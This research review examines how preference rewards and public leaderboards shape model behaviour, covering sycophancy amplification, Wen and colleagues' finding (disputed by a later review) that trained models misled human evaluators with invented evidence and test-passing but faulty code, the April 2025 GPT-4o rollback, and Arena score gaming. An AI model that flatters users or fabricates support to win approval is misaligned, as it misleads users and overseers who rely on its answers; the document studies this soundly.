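For behaviour that is either present or absent, one can calculate the effect of training without assuming normal distributions. Shapira and colleagues do this for answers that endorse a user's false belief. If the starting model agrees with the user in a fraction *p* of its answers, the best policy under the penalised objective agrees in a fraction

$$p' = \frac{p\,M_1}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}$$

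Here *M*₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and *M*₀ is the same average over the answers that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common exactly when *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀.

Suppose that every answer agreeing with the user scores 0.3 higher than every answer correcting them, so that agreeing answers would win 57% of votes. A model that starts out agreeing 10% of the time will agree 33% of the time after training with β at 0.2, and 69% with β at 0.1. But a model that starts at 0.1% will reach only 0.45% with β at 0.2. Shapira and colleagues point out that the amplification almost disappears if the starting model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. More knowledgeable models should therefore be safer on familiar facts, though they may still be unsure about the difficult questions people bring them.

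Under light training, whether the model agrees with users more or less often depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse the result. To adapt one of the researchers' examples, suppose that every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 in 95% of cases and 5 in the rest, so corrections have the higher average. If the model starts out agreeing half of the time, light training (β = 2) lowers that rate slightly, to 49%, but heavier training (β = 1) raises it to 75% because of the rare high-scoring answers. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after a short training run could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

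Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models give higher rewards to answers that agree with a mistaken user. They used questions from factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged an answer the model had already given. The reward models, which had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave a higher average reward to answers that agreed with the user on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

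The researchers then tested whether these gaps predict how best-of-N selection changes the chosen answers, using answers written by a different language model. A larger N made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the other prompts. The same reward can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more willing to correct people on others, so the overall effect depends on the mix of questions. A version of the model with full reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than the version before it, but this comparison involves only one pair of models.

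The prediction held up on answers from a different model, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The figure of 30% to 40% is less certain. The researchers produced the agreeing answers by telling a model to support the user and never admit that the user might be wrong, and the corrections by telling it to put factual accuracy first. The two sets of answers may also differ in length, tone and hedging, which the researchers did not control for. Some of the measured preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for a warmer or more assertive style. At least one prompt also contains no mistake to correct, since it asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

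### A bias that did not grow

Sometimes a bias in the reward has little effect on the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards from Skywork's second-generation 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of the reward models that favoured unhedged wrong answers in *One Bias After Another*. In the runs without a length penalty, the trained model's stated confidence and its accuracy on trivia questions stayed at their starting levels across four repetitions.

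The formula suggests that the reward may have had little variation to act on. An audit adds or removes a hedge deliberately, but the starting model may rarely produce both a hedged and an unhedged answer to the same question. Other features that go with confidence may also have lowered the reward, and 600 training steps may have been too few to bring the policy close to its optimum. Whatever the reason, an audit of the reward model alone would have poorly predicted the trained model's behaviour.

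### Higher approval without higher accuracy

The experiments so far mostly used models to judge the results, but Wen and colleagues used people. In one of the three settings they tested, training on Arena votes raised approval but barely changed correctness.

In that setting, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers repeated this with a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments. They also trained another model to write short programs. As a stand-in for human judgment, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests of their own. The stand-in correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better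 than true correctness did (0.49).

Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code and write tests. The freelancers who judged the answers could consult the passage. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
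| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

When the reward came from judgments of arguments, the freelancers did worse than chance after training. They had found the task hard from the start, so the result applies more to questions at the limit of what people can check than to everyday chat.

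Carelessness does not explain the results. The freelancers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them. The effect was also widespread, since 76% of the freelancers made more errors after the model was trained with the Arena reward.

Evaluators' written comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both options. After training, the evidence it invented supported its choice, and its arguments were consistent. In one case it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs it wrote after training had more tangled logic, so the students evaluating them relied more on their own tests, which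 the programs often passed. One program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The program written before training failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, led people to accept more wrong outputs.

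However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on the experiment. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claims. In the version on the ICLR Blogposts site, they add that they do not dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

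One detail in the original work may matter here. Wen and colleagues list the question and the answer options as the model's input during training on the passage task, but not the passage. If the list is complete, the model had little chance to become more accurate and every reason to invent evidence. (Some of its arguments do appear to draw on the passage, so it may have seen part of the text.)

The design is still the right one for this question because it measures human approval and correctness separately on the same outputs. But until someone repeats all three experiments without the bugs, the percentages, including the increase in accepted errors with the Arena reward, are weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people.

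### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-known case in a deployed product, although OpenAI has explained it without publishing the underlying measurements. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, introduced alongside other changes that included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had helped limit sycophancy.

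The covariance formula shows how this could happen. If developers add a second reward *r*₂ with weight *w* to the main reward *r*₁, the shift in agreement *a* is

$$\Delta a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, r_1) + w\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, r_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose agreement has a covariance of −0.02 with the main reward and 0.05 with users' ratings. Training then makes the model less agreeable as long as *w* is below 0.4, and more agreeable above that. The ratings do not need to be bad in general for this to happen. OpenAI noted that they are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. (The numbers are only an illustration, because the company has not published the weights or covariances.)

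Besides the A/B tests with a small share of users, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Internal testers had discussed sycophancy as a risk. They did not explicitly flag it in this model, though some mentioned a change in its tone and style. OpenAI later said it was a mistake to launch despite the testers' doubts.

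The update went out on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned more hands-on testing and an optional trial phase for users to give feedback before a launch.

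## Tuning models on a leaderboard's own votes

A developer can use a public leaderboard as a training signal in two ways. It can train a model on the leaderboard's prompts and votes. It can also submit many versions of a model and release the one that voters like best. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. Arena permits both. On its site, Arena encourages visitors to try codenamed test models because their feedback can "directly influence which models move forward".

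### What developers receive

A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena sends to the model, but it gets the votes only if Arena shares them. Under LMArena's mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a developer testing an unreleased model received the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Arena's newer policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still provides for sharing conversations from these tests with developers.

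Everyone else can use the public datasets. One contains about 106,000 battles from the summer of 2024, including the prompts. Larger releases, with nearly 2 million battles, mostly list only the two models, the winner, the language and the type of task, which is enough to recompute a leaderboard but not to train a reward model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied who benefits most from this arrangement. They combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard snapshots covering 243 models from 42 developers. Between January and March 2025, they also collected 5,864 battles themselves, in which they asked the anonymous models to identify their developers.

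Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI developer with models on the leaderboard. Some had submitted those models themselves. The project began when they got the impression in late 2024 that Arena was showing Cohere's Aya Expanse less often than proprietary models. Arena, whose reputation was at stake, published a rebuttal titled *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

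Singh and colleagues estimate from the number of battles each developer's models appeared in that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Because all developers' shares add up to 100% but each prompt goes to two models, a developer with a fifth of the data could have seen the prompts from as many as two fifths of the battles.

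LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one leaves out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Large developers receive more data partly because they have more models, but Arena also shows some models more often. On one day, an unreleased Google model appeared in 52 (34%) of the 152 battles the researchers collected. The highest daily rate for any model from the Allen Institute for AI was about 3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

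A model also stops receiving prompts when Arena retires it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models were in ten battles or fewer on average over about seven weeks in spring 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, so it probably accounts for little of the imbalance in data. But it can distort scores. In the researchers' simulation of four models, the kind of task changed gradually, and removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking because that model's old results no longer reflected what voters were asking for.

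### Training on Arena data

To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each version was trained on about 166,000 examples, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, the benchmark of 500 hard Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

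| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Lead over the opponent in Elo points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains do not carry over to tasks outside Arena.

LMArena objected that the experiment provides no evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. This is a fair criticism of reading the 112% as a gain on the leaderboard. Although ArenaHard's rankings have tracked Arena's closely, they might not do so for a model trained on Arena data. LLM judges also tend to favour bold type and lists more strongly than people do, so human voters might have seen a smaller improvement.

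The experiment also does not separate learning the prompts from learning the style. Arena examples differ from the examples they replaced in both questions and answers. The model may have learned to answer the kinds of question in ArenaHard, or it may have picked up a format and tone that GPT-4o rates highly. The answers may also have been better examples for general chat than a collection with a lot of code and mathematics. One could test the effect of style by training on the same Arena prompts with plainer but equally accurate answers.

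MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires before fine-tuning, so the model's answers could become more useful while its score stays flat. However, a flat score makes a large gain in general knowledge unlikely.

Singh and colleagues found some direct evidence that past prompts help to predict future ones. In a set of 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% counting near-duplicates. Since more than 90% did not recur, memorising answers would bring only a small advantage. Knowing what kinds of questions visitors ask is probably more useful. Developers can use that knowledge without training on any Arena text, for instance by changing the proportions of their other training data or by writing their own similar prompts.

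### Choosing the best of many variants

In March 2025, the month before Meta released Llama 4, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena's main site. Between January and March they found 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic labs. Meta had 43 including those on Arena's image leaderboard. Each extra variant also gives its developer more data. When the researchers ran three private variants instead of one, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

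These counts rely on the models' replies about their own identity, which can be wrong. Some test systems that identified themselves as ChatGPT belonged to Arena, and a few of the Meta attributions rest on one or two replies. But Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta with testing before the release, as it had many other developers, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

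Testing many variants raises the winner's score partly through luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. A developer who submits 50 identical models and keeps the highest score gains about 14 points on average, because the largest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The two sides hardly disagree about the effect of luck. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 18 points, using an approximation that runs high, and LMArena reported 11 from its own simulation.

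The larger numbers in the paper come from variants that really differ. In the researchers' main simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 100 points for 10 variants. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants. Arena objects in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had assumed. Arena also says that helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

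Suppose the 50 variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, one of the values Singh and colleagues consider. By the paper's formulas, the winner's measured score will then be about 47 points above the average variant's. Only 4 of those points are luck and will disappear as new votes arrive, while the other 43 reflect a real preference among Arena's voters.

A variant can have a real lead with voters without being better in quality. In the earlier example where quality and the feature were unrelated, quality accounted for 31% of the variation in what voters liked. If the variants differ in the same proportions, only about 13 of the 43 points come from quality and the other 30 from the feature. New votes would still show all 43 points, so continued voting removes the statistical bias, as Arena argues, but not the effect of selecting for superficial features. Nobody outside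 the companies knows how much of a lead comes from such features in practice.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena itself. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter Aya Vision model twice, without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, so LMArena rightly dismissed the gap as noise. If these are 95% margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and keeping the higher score would gain a developer about 6 points.

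The second pair was two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter Aya Vision model, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it is probably real. A test of only two models is weak evidence of how much a developer could gain by testing 27.

An experimental Gemini model took first place on the leaderboard on 14 November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues consider this pace implausible unless developers were testing several variants at once. The pace is only circumstantial evidence of such testing, since a developer may have had the next version ready for other reasons.

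### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. As Heise reported in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the company advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick, one of the new models, which placed it above GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers soon noticed that the model Meta had submitted to Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one they could download. Meta had disclosed that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but many readers took it to describe the public model.

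Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's experimental Llama 4 model. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The experimental version had ranked second, or fifth with style control, while the public version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

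Luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places. Choosing the best of 27 identical variants would add only about 13 points, and in the Aya Vision test a gap of 17 points spanned just four models. Deliberate tuning for voters is a much better explanation. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was a model customised for human preference. Arena also said that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what it expected, and promised to update the rules.

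Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said of the submission, "we experiment with all types of custom variants", and described this one as a chat-optimised version that also did well on Arena. According to the news report carrying this statement in the AI Incident Database, Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, responded to wider complaints about Llama 4 by blaming uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their software. He also denied that Meta had trained on benchmark test sets.

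The case shows that a developer can move a model far up the leaderboard by tuning it for Arena's voters. It shows less about whether the tuning made the model worse in other ways. Meta had not released the experimental version, so outsiders could not run it on other benchmarks, and the published battles contain voters' preferences, not verified answers. Singh and colleagues also could not see the scores of Meta's other variants, so they could not tell how much of the result came from selecting among variants rather than from training.

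Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed this a few weeks later in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Mark Zuckerberg*. By then the public version had slipped to 35th. Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for benchmarks like Arena had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product or the most usage. Meta would instead rely on what users of its own assistant said they wanted and how they behaved.

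That account of the problem is frank, but it comes from someone with an interest in playing down a poor ranking. The proposed remedy still relies on preference signals, since users' ratings and behaviour are both signals of that kind. OpenAI had just withdrawn a GPT-4o update that did well on both.

In a Financial Times interview in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further than Zuckerberg had. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, LeCun said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He added that Zuckerberg was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

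### Arena's rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues asked Arena for five changes: publish every variant's score, limit how many variants a developer can test (for instance, to three at a time), retire open and proprietary models in equal proportion, choose battles to reduce uncertainty, and list all retired models. They also accused Arena of having an unstated policy that favoured a few developers.

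LMArena answered that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena had capacity to test. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised that a future version of the rules would say explicitly that all developers may test several variants. A developer who read the earlier rules might not have realised how much testing LMArena permitted.

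Arena had also written that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which prevents developers from reporting just their highest test result. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this unsatisfying because a developer can still release whichever variant scored highest. He asked for a note beside each leading model listing the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores. The experimental Maverick was an exception to Arena's rule, because it appeared on the leaderboard without being publicly available.

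Several rules did change:

- From 15 June 2025, Arena recorded retired models in a public list.
- From July 2025, it undertook to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, with the models' names but not necessarily the conversations. The newer policy promises only a fraction of its data.
- On 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that developers had first tested anonymously. The label stays until enough new votes arrive after the release.
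- By April 2026, a developer that wanted a score before its model's full release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

The last rule directly addresses the confusion over Maverick. The April text, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A developer could have used one to change the style of its model's answers on Arena without retraining. The newer version of the policy omits that permission.

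The "preliminary" label is a sensible response to lucky scores, but these accounted for only 4 of the 47 points in the example with 50 variants, and the label does not address the other 43. The policy also sets no fixed limit on variants. Developers still receive their test results privately and can withdraw a model before the test is complete. Only a fifth of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model.

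Arena defended this practice in its first response to the paper, quoted by The Decoder, arguing that if testing and data help developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". That position is reasonable only to the extent that voters' preferences are a good guide to quality.

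## Style-controlled rankings

Arena also calculates scores with a method called style control, which is meant to account for voters' taste for long and well-formatted answers. It uses the same votes but estimates how much length and formatting sway voters in general, then scores each model as if the two answers in every battle had been equal on those features. Arena's main text ranking now uses style control by default.

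### The regression

Arena's ordinary regression has one coefficient per model. Style control adds one for each superficial feature. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that introduced the method in August 2024, uses four features: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The log-odds that model A beats model B are then

$$s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

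Each *z* measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and the matching *γ* measures how strongly voters respond to it. A single fit estimates all the coefficients, and the leaderboard shows only the *s* values.

A gap of 20 tokens is hardly noticeable between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20. LMSYS therefore divides each difference by the sum:

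$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

This gives about 0.02 for 520 tokens against 500, and 0.33 for 40 against 20, 17 times as much. A final step converts the results to standard deviations so that the coefficients for length and lists are comparable.

Style control uses the same votes to estimate both how good a model is and how much the length of its answers helped it. It can separate the two because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. Suppose model A beats model B 62% of the time when A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and 50% of the time when A's answer is one standard deviation shorter. In log-odds, the gap between the models plus the length effect is 0.5, and the gap minus the length effect is 0, so each is 0.25. At equal lengths, A would win 56% of the time, a lead of 43 Elo points.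 If A wrote the longer answer in nine battles out of ten, it would win 61% overall, and the ordinary regression would put its lead at 78 points.

If A's answers were always exactly one standard deviation longer than B's, battles between A and B would determine only the total of 0.5. The regression would have to estimate the length effect from other models' battles. It can do this because all models share the same *γ*, but sharing *γ* assumes that voters reward length equally, regardless of which model wrote the answer or what the question was.

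### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Four months before Arena's post, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had applied the same idea to an LLM judge in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers fitted a regression with terms for the gap between the two models, the difference in length between their answers, and the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. They then set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win rates over all instructions.

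Unlike Arena's, their length term is the plain difference in length divided by its standard deviation, with extreme values flattened. Lengths of 500 and 520 therefore count the same as lengths of 20 and 40. Each model also has its own length coefficient.

To test the correction, the researchers asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. An ideal correction would leave the win rate roughly unchanged unless the content also changed.

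| Model | Version of AlpacaEval | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Original | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

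In the original version, one sentence asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 14 points. The correction reduced this gain to less than 2 points. Asking for concise answers still lowered the win rate by 8 points, perhaps because the shorter answers left out useful information.

The ranking changed considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. Several open models trained on preferences fell, including a Mistral model from the company Snorkel, which dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider these drops consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

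The correction also raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for this improvement is only moderate (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking did not control for style at the time, so the closer match does not show that the corrected scores measure quality apart from length. It suggests that GPT-4 gave more weight to length than Arena's voters did, which fits the stronger preferences that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4.

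Developers can also exploit a correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. In the altered data, the model did well whenever the lengths matched, so the regression attributed its losses to brevity. Length control raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers then reduced this to 12.2% by penalizing large length coefficients. Arena's shared coefficient makes this trick harder because one model's answers have little influence on it.

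### Arena's results in 2024

When LMSYS fitted the regression to Arena's votes, length mattered far more than formatting:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes all four features, an advantage of one standard deviation in length is worth about 43 Elo points, and the same advantage in lists is worth about 5. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included part of the effect of length. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the regression.

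LMSYS presented the results as an explanation for why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
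| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

When LMSYS controlled for style, a newer version of GPT-4o kept first place in the overall ranking, but Grok-2 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from sharing sixth place to being 14 places apart. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. These models are long out of date, but the results show how much controlling for style can change a ranking.

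### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and tone to the style controls in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 98 Elo points.

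This raw win rate exaggerates the effect of tone. Chen and colleagues note that recent models seemed more expressive than earlier ones, so a cheerful answer may often have come from a better model. In the full regression, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one, and close to zero for emojis, compared with 0.238 for length.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the model to "roast" them and rewarded it for complying. The tone voters prefer thus depends on the request, but the regression gives each tone a single coefficient.

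With style, tone and emojis all controlled, Grok 3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard with different voters. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat application where people talk to a model of their choice. The company occasionally shows them a second answer from another model, hides both models' names and asks which answer they prefer.

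Length had a large effect here too. The left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If left and right positions are equivalent and the remaining votes are ties, the longer answer won 3.35 times as often as it lost, which is a lead of about 210 Elo points. That is much more than the 43 points per standard deviation on Arena, but 2,000 tokens is an extreme gap, and the raw win rates also reflect which models wrote the longer answers.

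Scale AI controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. Its measure of length is the plain difference in tokens, so its coefficients would not be directly comparable with Arena's. The ranks in September 2025 show what each control did:

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
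| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when length was controlled for. OpenAI's o3 often answered without Markdown and rose four places when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone.

Surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but slower answers may also be more careful. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone. If the extra thinking improved its answers, the control also removed some credit the model deserved for quality. That loss may be small, because Scale AI found that thinking helped mainly on difficult prompts, which were a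 minority.

### From an option to the default

Style control began as an optional view and had become Arena's usual method by the summer of 2025. The clearest evidence is a changelog entry from 26 August 2025, in which Arena made an exception for the search leaderboard. That leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes on search answers differently and the company wanted to study this first. The changelog starts in July 2025 and records no switch to style control for text, so Arena had probably switched by then.

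The text ranking apparently still used style control in 2026. After Arena ranked Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the model was in the website's top ten but missing from the published data. Arena updated the data by hand, which suggests that the website and the style-controlled file were supposed to match.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the same developer as the one that had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term to correct for each bias to its regressions for text, vision, search and documents.

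Hardly anyone would call appearing on the left a merit, but sharing a developer with the previous model might be one, because a model may continue a conversation more coherently if a related model began it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found in July 2025 that Gemini 2.5 models did worse after the first vote in a conversation, but the decline was smaller when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model.

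Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of the leaderboard from June 2025, shows how much style control mattered for newer models. Two Google models held the top two places with or without it. A model each from DeepSeek, xAI and OpenAI tied for third in the ordinary ranking. With style control, the OpenAI model rose to second, while the DeepSeek and xAI models fell to sixth and seventh.

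Scores at the top are now so close that small differences in style could decide the order. On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking by 7 points, and 26 points separated first place from tenth (Arena, 2026). If voters respond to length as they did in 2024, a model whose answers average 0.2 standard deviations longer than its opponents' would gain about 9 points in a ranking without style control. Voters may have changed since then, although LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable up to July 2025.

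### When the correction removes quality

Style control uses answers as the models wrote them, so the length coefficient includes the effect of anything that tends to come with length. LMSYS acknowledges that, for example, a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

Suppose voters' preference for length itself adds 0.10 to the log-odds of winning for each standard deviation of length, and the better quality of longer answers adds another 0.15. The regression will estimate a coefficient of 0.25 and attribute all of it to style. If a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than its rival's and have the usual gain in quality, it should lead by 0.15, or 26 Elo points, but style control will remove that lead. The coefficient can also understate how much voters like length, for example if models tend to write longer but worse answers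 when they are uncertain.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that people dislike padded answers, which suggests that style control could overcorrect for length. If Arena's voters share this dislike, the positive coefficient for length would reflect the content of long answers, and removing it would penalise models for being thorough. However, Arena's voters may be less critical of padding.

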